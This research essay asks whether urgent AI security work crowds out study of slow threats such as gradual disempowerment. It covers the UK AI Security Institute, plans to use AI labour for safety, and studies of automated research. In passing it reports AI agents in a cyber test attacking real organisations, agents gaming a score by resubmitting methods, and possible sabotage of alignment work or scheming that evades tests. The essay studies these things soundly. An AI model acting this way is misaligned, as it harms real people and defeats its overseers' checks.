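The AI Security Institute's blog had 97 posts in mid-November 2026, which allow a rough comparison of its output before and after the renaming. The table groups the posts by subject, judged from their titles and one-line summaries, because many have no subject label and the labels can be misleading. The last row contains posts about testing methods, partnerships or the institute in general.

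| Subject | Before the renaming (25 posts) | After the renaming (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | 6 (24%) | 40 (56%) |
| Human influence, society and the economy | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Methods, partnerships and general news | 17 (68%) | 24 (33%) |

Posts on misuse and loss of control increased greatly, but mostly in place of general announcements. Posts on people and society kept roughly the same share and became more frequent, going from 2 in about a year to 8 in 21 months. A field that gave emergencies strict priority should have produced fewer posts on people and society as acute work expanded.

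The numbers are small enough that moving a couple of posts between rows would change the percentages. Posts also vary a lot in how much work they represent, and some research gets no post at all, including the institute's largest persuasion result of 2026.

The eight later posts are also mixed. Four are about how AI influences people: a study of how people use chatbots for political information, one on how AI persuades, one on flattery, and a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. The others are an outline of the societal resilience work, an announcement of grants, an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, and a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity. The productivity study is useful, but it doesn't cover who will receive the income if those workers are no longer needed. As far as their summaries show, none of the eight addresses what happens to a state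 that stops depending on its citizens.

### Where the grants went

The institute's grants lean more clearly towards acute threats. In October 2024 it offered up to £200,000 per project for systemic safety, which means protecting the parts of society that use AI rather than fixing the models. It announced 20 winners the following April, so these awards cost at most about £4 million.

According to the trade association techUK (2025), a Challenge Fund for research into preventing misuse followed in March 2025. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, which the institute runs with outside partners, chose its first 60 projects and reported total funding of £27 million. That is nearly seven times the maximum possible cost of the systemic safety awards, although the partners provided some of the money.

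All of this happened before the break-ins of July 2026, so if the institute underfunds research on society, the cause predates those emergencies. One possible cause is that alignment had many more researchers ready to apply.

### The persuasion experiments

The institute's best counterexample to crowding out is its research on persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg, who works at both Oxford and the institute, described a programme that had run for several years and included more than 100,000 participants and hundreds of political issues in a talk at Cambridge, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026). He also previewed new experiments that matched leading AI systems against skilled human persuaders.

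He and his colleagues published the results in June as a preprint. The AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. To find out whether this persuasion affected what people do as well as what they say, the researchers also compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Both tried to persuade people to donate real money to Save the Children, and the AI was nearly three times as effective.

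Real donations are better evidence than survey answers because giving costs money. But few people have strong objections to Save the Children, and talking somebody into a donation is probably easier than changing their vote. Participants in the experiments had also agreed to the conversations, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its AI.

An organisation that cared only about emergencies could still want research on AI persuasion, because it could treat persuasion as one more dangerous capability to measure before a model's release. A hostile government could use persuasive AI in the last week of an election, and a criminal could use it to persuade an employee to reveal a password. The institute lists the second use in its agenda, where it says that its knowledge of human influence should inform its work on cyberattacks.

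The slow version involves no attacker. If AI systems explain, advise and argue better than people do, people may gradually leave these jobs to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues argue in discussing culture. The experiments show that AI has the ability this would require, but studies of single conversations can't show how opinions shift over ten years when everybody talks to such systems every day.

The canvassing result also matters politically. Parties need volunteers to knock on doors, and volunteers can leave if they dislike the party's direction. A party that gets better results from AI needs volunteers less, so it can more easily ignore them. Volunteers would then lose a little of the kind of leverage that workers and taxpayers have. Nobody has tested this, but party membership and volunteer numbers would be easy to track.

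The persuasion research is partly about a slow threat, and it continued while the institute's cyber work was expanding fast. But this is limited evidence, because the study came out about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the researchers had finished it before the year's worst emergencies.

### After the incidents of 2026

In August, the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. It then made its testing environment more secure, though some of this work was still unfinished in October. It also investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had carried out the attack, and tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly.

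No figures seem to be public for how many staff this took or what they had been doing before. None of the eight blog posts after the incident report is about human influence, society or the economy, but this is only weak evidence that staff were moved off these topics. Such posts had made up only about one in eight since the renaming, and at that rate eight in a row without one would happen about a third of the time by chance.

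The incidents have also brought the institute new duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government said in October that the institute would work with two other public bodies on ways to respond to and contain incidents with AI agents. Work like this could take up any new staff. But the Budget later that month included £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If that unit takes over the emergency work, the institute's researchers could return to longer projects. Whether the unit does so will depend partly on whom it hires, because the people who best understand these incidents already work at the institute.

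HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million for testing models and developing technical standards, but doesn't say over how many years. The same announcement includes £165 million for defence against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber programmes, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. The three security sums total £415 million. If the government spent that over four years (a period assumed for illustration), the security programmes would get about ten times as much as the research on jobs.

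Even so, the money for jobs is new, and the government announced it during a security crisis. The funding also suggests that ministers do not see the institute as the only place for economic questions. The institute had done its productivity study alongside the government's Future of Work Unit. Looking only at the institute would therefore understate how much the British state does about slow threats.

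A less noticed change may matter more for one slow threat, the delegation of government decisions to AI. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The Cabinet Office also leads AI adoption across the civil service, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute is now well placed to measure how much authority officials hand over to AI. But it would report to a department responsible for speeding up AI adoption, and it could lose support if its findings were unwelcome.

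### The American centre

The American government made a similar choice. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The priorities it announced included testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and assessing foreign AI systems, but nothing comparable to the British work on societal resilience. The new priorities followed a change of president and, as in Britain, were not a response to an AI emergency.

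The two institutes have worked together since 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Their joint assessment in July 2026 was narrower, covering only the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

The relationship became harder that September, when President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The British government has since negotiated with the White House to keep its access. Tests for dangerous capabilities depend on this access because they are meant to find problems before release. Much of the research on persuasion, jobs and overreliance can use models already on sale, so a dispute like this would interrupt it less.

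## The plan to redirect AI labour to safety once AI research is automated

Acute and slow threats now compete mainly for people, but the leading AI companies expect AI systems to do much of the safety work later. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra said that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve AI doing more to make later AI safe, though some are vaguer than others about when. Cotra was then an adviser at Coefficient Giving, a foundation that makes many of the field's grants. She has since joined METR, according to Wiblin.

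### A year of very fast research

Cotra's version of the plan depends on "crunch time", a period when she imagines AI doing all or nearly all of the research at a leading company. Progress that would otherwise take 10 to 30 years might then take a year or two. Without a deliberate slowdown, she thinks people might have about 12 months before AI becomes superintelligent and could easily take over the world. She is unsure how long this window would last, and also mentions two and six years.

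During that time, companies would move AI labour from improving AI to protecting people from it. The first systems able to do this work would help align and control the next generation, which would help with the one after. The companies mainly have alignment in mind, but Cotra would use the labour more widely. AI could find and repair security flaws in power grids before attackers exploit them. It could also speed up the detection of new pathogens and the manufacture of protective equipment.

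She also hopes AI could help people reason together, find policies many of them would accept, and negotiate agreements between countries. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, raised several of Forethought's concerns, including lock-in of particular values and harsh competition among AI systems. Cotra thought better tools for reasoning and negotiation might help with many of these. Her version of the plan therefore includes work on slow threats, though she expects AI to be worse at this kind of work than at technical research.

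The plan needs a window long enough for people to notice and use, which Cotra puts at six months or more. It also needs AI that people can trust or at least control. A misaligned system might sabotage alignment research, and Cotra points out that it would have similar reasons to sabotage tools that improve public reasoning, because people who reason better might realise that it is misaligned.

Anthropic is already part of the way to automated research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment, but Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

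### Remedies that take longer than the window

Cotra says that a 12-month timeline favours very short-term work over work with a long lead time, at least during crunch time and possibly before. This would displace much of the work on slow threats even if no emergency occurred. A new way of finding flaws in a model can be useful within weeks, whereas a constitutional protection for citizens who no longer pay much tax would take years to adopt.

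Her answer is that people should specialise now in whatever AI will do worst when the time comes, and in whatever takes a long time regardless of who does it. Her examples are stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, and making a treaty between the United States and China a familiar idea. She thinks it takes years for politicians to become willing to consider an idea like that, and AI could then work out the details.

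Suppose crunch time starts at the beginning of 2032 and lasts a year, and a remedy takes five years to put in place. Work on the remedy then has to start by the beginning of 2028. Leaving the research to AI therefore makes the years before crunch time more important for slow threats, but people are already busy with emergencies in those years.

Crunch time may also come sooner. Cotra expected that AI would beat the best human experts at every kind of remote work by the early 2030s. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a series of lectures in late 2026, speaking only for himself. In the published version, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) expect much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. If they are right, it is already too late to complete a five-year remedy before the window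 closes.

### How companies would divide the labour

Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies never carry out the redirection. They would be under great pressure to stay ahead of competitors. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. That could be more than its human safety staff, but it would be very little safety work relative to how fast the other 99,900 were changing AI.

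When she gave the interview, no company had said what fraction of its AI labour it would move. OpenAI had made a related pledge in 2023, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team responsible told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never delivered, and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The pledge would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing power as the company acquired more. If the total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

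No company appears to have committed to a fraction since. Amodei's September essay on pacing and Altman's reply led to promises about outside evaluators, which do not set how much labour goes to safety. A few days after the essay, Anthropic published figures on its computing power. Raj reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of that used for the AI-driven part of the work. The week ended before Anthropic began searching its records for incidents, so that search did not inflate the figures.

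Six per cent is 60 times the share in Cotra's illustration, which suggests that her example was pessimistic about the present. But she was describing a race at its most intense, and Anthropic reported a measurement without promising to maintain it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. On 19 November people were still asking for commitments. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wanted companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. The strongest public model then scored 169.

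The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes setting such shares by law. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving AI. The safety minimum might start at 5% and rise.

The following table applies three possible shares to Cotra's 100,000 AI workers, assuming that slow threats get 1% to 5% of the safety work, as in the crude count of people from McAleese's lists. A share of computing power is only a rough guide to a share of labour.

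| Share of AI labour on safety | Workers on safety | Workers on slow threats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, Cotra's illustration | 100 | 1 to 5 |
| 6%, what Anthropic measured in July 2026 | 6,000 | 60 to 300 |
| 25%, the minimum that the AI Futures Project proposes | 25,000 | 250 to 1,250 |

In the second and third rows, a single company would have more AI workers on slow threats than the 15 to 57 people in the whole field today. But the last column could still be zero in every row, because a company that follows Shah and colleagues' reasoning would consider structural work outside its job.

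A legal minimum for safety work in general would not prevent this, since a company could meet it entirely with alignment research. The AI Futures Project also considers a cap on the risk a company may create each month, but warns that it may not reward long-run safety research. The cap would probably reward work on gradual disempowerment even less, since that risk hardly changes from month to month.

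Regulators would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Cotra doubts that governments have inspectors with enough technical knowledge to tell, because much safety research also improves AI. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the research, so that any company using its safety quota to improve its models would be helping its rivals. Inspectors could identify structural research much more easily. A study of how citizens could keep their leverage over the state, for example, does not improve a model, so a law could set a small separate minimum for such work without much risk of cheating.

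Cotra wants companies to raise the safety share gradually, because large organisations rarely manage a sudden change of direction. She also wants them to report how they divide staff, AI labour and model fine-tuning between safety and capabilities. Those reports could easily include a line for work on the economy and the state.

### Whether abundant AI labour ends the competition

The strongest objection to worrying about crowding out is that there may be enough AI labour for every problem. Christiano thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost every task. Assigning a thousand of them to study gradual disempowerment would barely reduce the number available to work on cyberattacks. Structural research also takes little computing power, because it mostly involves reading, arguing and analysing statistics rather than training large models.

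This is a good answer to the simple version of crowding out, in which a larger field has no labour left over, because companies could have enough labour to research slow threats during crunch time. They might still choose not to, because demand for computing power would exceed supply at the prices people would then pay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that has to divide its chips among customers, capability research and safety. He cites a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

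In Gan's baseline scenario, a developer that proceeds at full speed has a 75% chance of losing control of AI. Giving safety more computing power, much of it early and all of it taken from customers, lowers the chance to 51%. These numbers come from assumptions and are not forecasts, but they illustrate how acute risk could remain high even after a large increase in safety labour, so that a company could always find an urgent use for more computing power. Gan's model counts only loss of control through misalignment as a catastrophe, so a company that used the same measure would see no benefit from research on gradual disempowerment.

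Emergencies could also take AI labour away from slow threats much more easily than they take people, even though there would be far more AI labour. A human political scientist is little use during a security breach, but the chips that run an AI political scientist can be switched to running an AI security engineer the same day.

Acute work may use a lot of computing power in normal times too. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, needs more computing power as the number of AI agents grows.

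Trusted human review would be even scarcer. According to Raj, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for further review each week, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. Automatic filtering makes sense for security alerts, most of which are presumably harmless, but it is harder to apply to political research, because nobody can quickly test whether a proposed constitution would keep citizens influential for 50 years.

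Suppose 1,000 AI researchers each write one report a day on slow threats, and 50 experienced people, working on nothing else, can each check two reports a week. They would check 100 of the 7,000 reports written each week. AI reviewers could choose the best 100, but then people would have to trust the reviewers. Cotra describes the same dilemma for AI labour in general, where people can either check everything and slow the work down, or stop checking and give AI the power to take over. She also notes that AI trained on human approval may learn to write proposals that merely look good to readers.

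More AI researchers may not help much with the hardest theoretical questions either. Cotra points out that a solution may require several insights, each building on the one before. A hundred systems working in parallel might find each insight sooner, but they would still have to find them in order.

Attention from politicians would be the hardest thing to increase. AI could work out which agreement would suit both the United States and China, but Cotra expects that officials from both countries would still have to meet, discuss and ratify it. After the American elections of November 2026, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggested measures that might pass soon. The first on his list would stop China from stealing AI models, tighten controls on chip exports, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and create ways to shut AI down.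 Congress may not follow this list, which mostly concerns security and accidents. Wiblin also expects a strong stand-alone AI law to be difficult to pass, even with public support.

Abundant AI labour would therefore shorten the search for a remedy much more than the time needed to adopt one.

### What foundations could buy and reserve

Cotra estimated that more than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money in 2025 paid for human work. She thought that within a few years most of it might go to computing power instead, if AI became better than most of the people the foundation funds. To prepare, the foundation could regularly test how well AI does its grantees' work and track its AI spending separately. It might eventually need billions of dollars ready to spend within months.

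Spending that much so quickly would be difficult. A grant at Coefficient Giving usually started with a junior employee and passed through two to four levels of approval, and Cotra thought a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour would need a different process. Donors might also hesitate for fear of emptying the endowment in response to a false alarm.

A company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself, or charge a price based on what it would gain by using the chips for its own research. A foundation could protect itself against rising prices by owning shares in chip makers, or by buying chips and renting them out until it needs them. Plenty of chips are outside the leading companies. Epoch AI, a research group, guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, a small part of the world's AI computing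 power. But a foundation with its own chips would still need permission to run the best models on them. Cotra expects access to be fairly open at the start of crunch time, because competition pushes companies to sell.

A funder could reserve part of this spending for slow threats. If a foundation set aside $1 billion for AI labour and reserved 5% of it, research on slow threats would get $50 million, a large sum for a subject with a few dozen specialists. The foundation would have to decide in advance who could release the reserve for an emergency. During COVID-19, scientists diverted existing grants to the virus before funders changed their plans, and a researcher with unrestricted computing credits could switch topics even faster. Some of the reserve should pay people to check the results, since computing power alone would produce more reports than anyone could read.

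It is unclear whether any funder has promised such a reserve. The non-profit Center for AI Safety gives researchers free computing power, but its *Compute Cluster* describes 80 chips for research on machine learning safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. It also intends to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, if stockholders approve, and mentions effects on workers as a possible focus. This is a lot of money for a slow problem, and some of it could pay for AI labour. But the fund will not support lobbying or political giving, which limits what it could do about citizens' influence over the state. Anthropic would also be paying for research on changes it profits from.

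### A transition that takes ten years

Cotra would rather not attempt all this in 12 months. If clear warning signs appeared, she would vote to make the transition at least ten times longer. She would prefer slow, steady progress to a ten-year pause followed by a sudden jump. She thinks slowing down and redirecting AI labour belong together, because the labour gives people something useful to do with the extra time.

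Semafor's *View* column describes a shorter delay in *AI 2040: Plan A*, another AI Futures Project proposal, in which the United States and China cooperate to pause frontier development for a couple of years. The United States could probably slow down somewhat by itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. Slowing American development would therefore slow China too. But a lead of about a year would cover little of a ten-year transition, which would almost certainly need China's agreement.

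If the transition took ten years, from 2032 to 2042, the five-year remedy in the earlier example would no longer have to start before crunch time. A government could spend the first five years working out the remedy with AI's help and the next five putting it in place. People would have ten times as long to check what AI produced, and voters could replace leaders who ignored the problem.

A longer transition would also make gradual disempowerment more likely. A deliberate slowdown could prolong the stage in which AI is partly aligned, which Davidson doubted would last long.

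Some proposals for slowing frontier AI development would also speed up the use of existing AI. The AI Futures Project's rule would direct at least 70% of computing power to customers, compared with the 45% that Gan assumes for a company at full speed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if automated research becomes too dangerous, governments should encourage companies to spread the benefits of existing AI faster. Firms and government offices would then have more AI to replace people with, so human influence could keep declining while the most advanced models barely changed. The slowdown would therefore delay a takeover by superintelligence much more reliably than it would delay lock-in.

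The best time to slow down may also differ between acute and slow threats. The AI Futures Project objects to fixed limits on research computing because they add most of the extra time early, when AI is less capable. It prefers extra time later, when the risk of going too fast is greater and AI can help more with alignment and governance. But a legislature that needs five years to change a constitution also benefits from extra time early on, especially while the state still depends on the people asking for the change.

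## Whether AI can automate structural research as well as technical safety research

Leaving slow threats to AI labour works only if AI can do the research. AI systems already do some technical safety research well, but their results in economics and other social sciences are more mixed. If AI speeds up technical work far more than structural work, slow threats could get more research than they do today but a much smaller share of the total.

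### What makes research easy to automate

Research is easier to automate when people can check the results. If an AI system proposes a training method to make models more honest, researchers can train a model that way and test it. But they can't fully test a plan for citizens to keep their leverage after a wage collapse until one happens.

Quick feedback also helps, because companies train AI systems by rewarding success. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI is so good at coding partly because developers can train it on whether the code ran, which is hard to fake. A policy paper has no such signal, and it is even harder to train AI to carry out a one-year plan with thousands of people.

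Research also needs data, and sometimes human authority. Technical safety researchers can generate more data by running more experiments on a model, but structural researchers studying states that lived on oil income have a limited number of cases. They may also need people with the authority to open tax records or decide which goals a society should have, and someone to persuade ministers to give interviews.

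*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise if people agree on the answer, as they do when judging whether a photo shows a bus. Supervision fails when human judgement is systematically wrong, because AI trained on that judgement will tend to make the mistakes reviewers miss.

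Scientists usually correct such mistakes by trying again. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues note that trying again works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They worry that it could fail for alignment, because a mistaken safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Research on gradual disempowerment has a similar problem, because people would not be able to try again after lock-in.

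A few months after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, one of its authors published a list of research projects for others to take up. The table gives rough judgements of how some of them compare with a typical technical task.

| Project | How to check the result | Time until feedback | Data | Human authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to lie less | Run it on published honesty tests | Hours | Unlimited | Almost none |
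| Simulate how ideas spread among hundreds of AI agents | Rerun it, though its likeness to a real society is debatable | Hours or days | Unlimited | Almost none |
| Study how the printing press shifted power | Ask historians to criticise it | Months | Limited to surviving records | Little |
| Find indicators of human influence | See whether they predict later losses of influence | Years | Partly in government and company files | Some, to get access |
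| Describe a good future with advanced AI | No agreed test | Decades, if ever | Very little | A lot, because people must decide what they want |

Cotra expects AI to be less helpful for work that is further from machine-learning research and software engineering. At the time of the interview, AI was helping her friends in machine learning much more than it helped her with grant decisions and unusual strategic questions. She worried that it might not become good at moral philosophy, negotiation or policy design by default.

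Her claim is probably right on average, but distance from machine learning is only a rough guide to what AI can automate. Simulating a population of AI agents is structural research, yet it closely resembles work AI already does well. And some alignment work is hard to check, such as combining many imperfect tests into one judgement about whether the next model is safe. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a model that is secretly scheming. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all share one blind spot, the chance is still 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to share more blind spots than human-written ones, because the systems writing them have similar training.

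### Automated work on known alignment failures

The strongest evidence for automation comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project led by Anthropic researchers. The researchers gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. It could then look at its own scores and the other agents' methods, and try again.

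Each problem had three to five tests. The score on a test was the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the new method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which rewards improvement on every test. For example, if a method closes 64% of the gap on two tests and 8% on a third, its score is

(0.64 × 0.64 × 0.08)^(1/3) = 0.32,

whereas the ordinary average would be 0.45. If it makes no progress on one test, the whole score is zero.

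The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so and cost about $4 an hour each, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

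The human researchers had only one attempt and could not improve their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, AI finds promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

People had already chosen failures with established benchmarks, which structural research mostly lacks, and had left out problems such as supervising an AI system whose work people cannot judge. The choice of tests mattered a great deal, because agents that worked on only one test found methods that did not generalise. A few agents also cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Monitors caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

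### Open-ended questions

The same model did much worse when it had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one to each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI, further credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

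The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to the human researchers'. They tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers warned them about many of the flaws the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

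Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made nearly all the same mistakes. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

A larger study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. Three AI systems wrote 117 computer science papers, and none reached the standard of a top conference. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts rated them much more favorably. It scored the papers from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. A foundation that used AI to review AI-written policy studies could overrate them in the same way.

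All of these were computer science questions, so distance from machine learning does not explain the failures. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could check every idea against a score, while those that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to recognise by themselves that an approach was not working.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside the company. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. But in the preceding six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of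 what the agents produced, and people decided which ideas and results to pursue. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the amount of work agents do may greatly overstate how much they speed up research.

### Economics and social science

Economics is a useful test because much of the research on slow threats would look like economics. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich has AI write complete papers on the effects of government policies, using public data. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 of these papers with 41 that human economists published in two leading journals. In the project's own tournament, which an AI model judged, the human papers won 82.9% of their matches.

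Li scored the ideas and the execution separately and attributed about 71% of the gap to ideas. The AI papers did about as well as the human ones at checking whether results held up under different assumptions. But 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers, and only seven AI papers beat the typical human paper on both ideas and execution. The comparison is hard on AI, since the human papers were those left after journals had rejected most submissions. AI models did the scoring, and the ones that rated ideas had learned from past publication decisions, so they may undervalue ideas unlike those journals have published.

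AI does better when somebody else has chosen the question. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a paper by Serafin Grundl in which AI agents and economists estimated the same causal effects. Their median estimates were similar, but the economists produced more extreme ones. AI reviewers ranked the three AI systems above the economists, though the reviewers may just prefer the way AI writes.

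AI did less well in a test of checking other people's work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well teams could assess whether quantitative social science was reproducible. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. Journal articles take a long time to appear, so agents newer than those tested might do better.

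Making analysis easier also creates new mistakes. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warns that AI makes it easy to try many versions of an analysis, which leaves more hidden choices behind the published one. He has the agent search for an analysis using some of the data, then tests the result on data it has not seen, much as Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden. A researcher comparing a dozen oil states would have hardly any data to hold back for such a test.

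AI may also be weaker on subjects that few people have studied. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) used 1.7 million economics abstracts to measure how much similar research existed for each paper in the Zurich project. AI papers scored better when more similar research existed, but human papers did not. Zampa calls the explanation suggestive because there were only 41 human papers and the AI judge may score familiar topics higher.

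If he is right, gradual disempowerment is a bad subject to leave to AI, because little has been written about it. People who write about it now would contribute their own findings and give later AI systems more to learn from. This is another reason to start early, although it rests on one correlation.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a very different field from machine learning, but AI has quickly caught up with people at it. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In the summer 2025 cup, one of the leading bots had come 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Many of the people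 who enter are not top forecasters, so winning the cup doesn't prove that AI is better than all of the world's best.

Forecasting has the quick feedback that structural research lacks. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events that happened by May. Developers can also test an AI system repeatedly on the same past event, which they can't do with human forecasters, who would remember the outcome. The developers give the system only information from before the event, see what it predicts, adjust its instructions and try again.

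*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) is by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company and who wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas AI can do a week of such analysis in half an hour. Some structural questions that seem to need wisdom may likewise need a great deal of reading instead.

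But slow threats call for conditional and causal forecasts. One example is whether citizens would have more influence in 2045 if AI companies had to pay everyone a dividend from 2030. This forecast is conditional because it is about what would happen if a government adopted the policy. It is also causal because forecasters must separate the policy's effect from existing differences between countries. Countries that adopt the policy may already have stronger democracies than those that don't.

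Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts still thought AI was behind the best human forecasters. Both people and AI have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which affects almost any forecast about slow threats. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to check their predictions over several years.

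Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on purely conceptual work, such as deciding what kind of influence people should keep in a world run mostly by AI. Such an experiment would be hard to grade for the same reason the work is hard to automate.

### An example with unequal speed-ups

The earlier workforce model assumed that everyone's productivity stayed the same. In this invented example, a field has 900 people on acute work and 100 on slow work, each producing one unit of research a year. AI then makes acute work 20 times faster and slow work twice as fast.

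| | People on acute work | Acute output | People on slow work | Slow output | Slow share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| With AI, nobody moves | 900 | 18,000 | 100 | 200 | 1.1% |
| With AI, 600 people move | 300 | 6,000 | 700 | 1,400 | 19% |

If no researchers change fields, research on slow threats doubles, but its share of safety research falls from 10% to about 1%. The need for research on slow threats could easily more than double over the same period, as the AI that automates research also replaces workers and officials.

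If 600 people move from acute to slow work, slow output rises to 14 times its original level, and acute output is still almost seven times what it was before AI. This assumes the 600 are as good at slow work as the original 100, but a security engineer would need years of training to reach that level.

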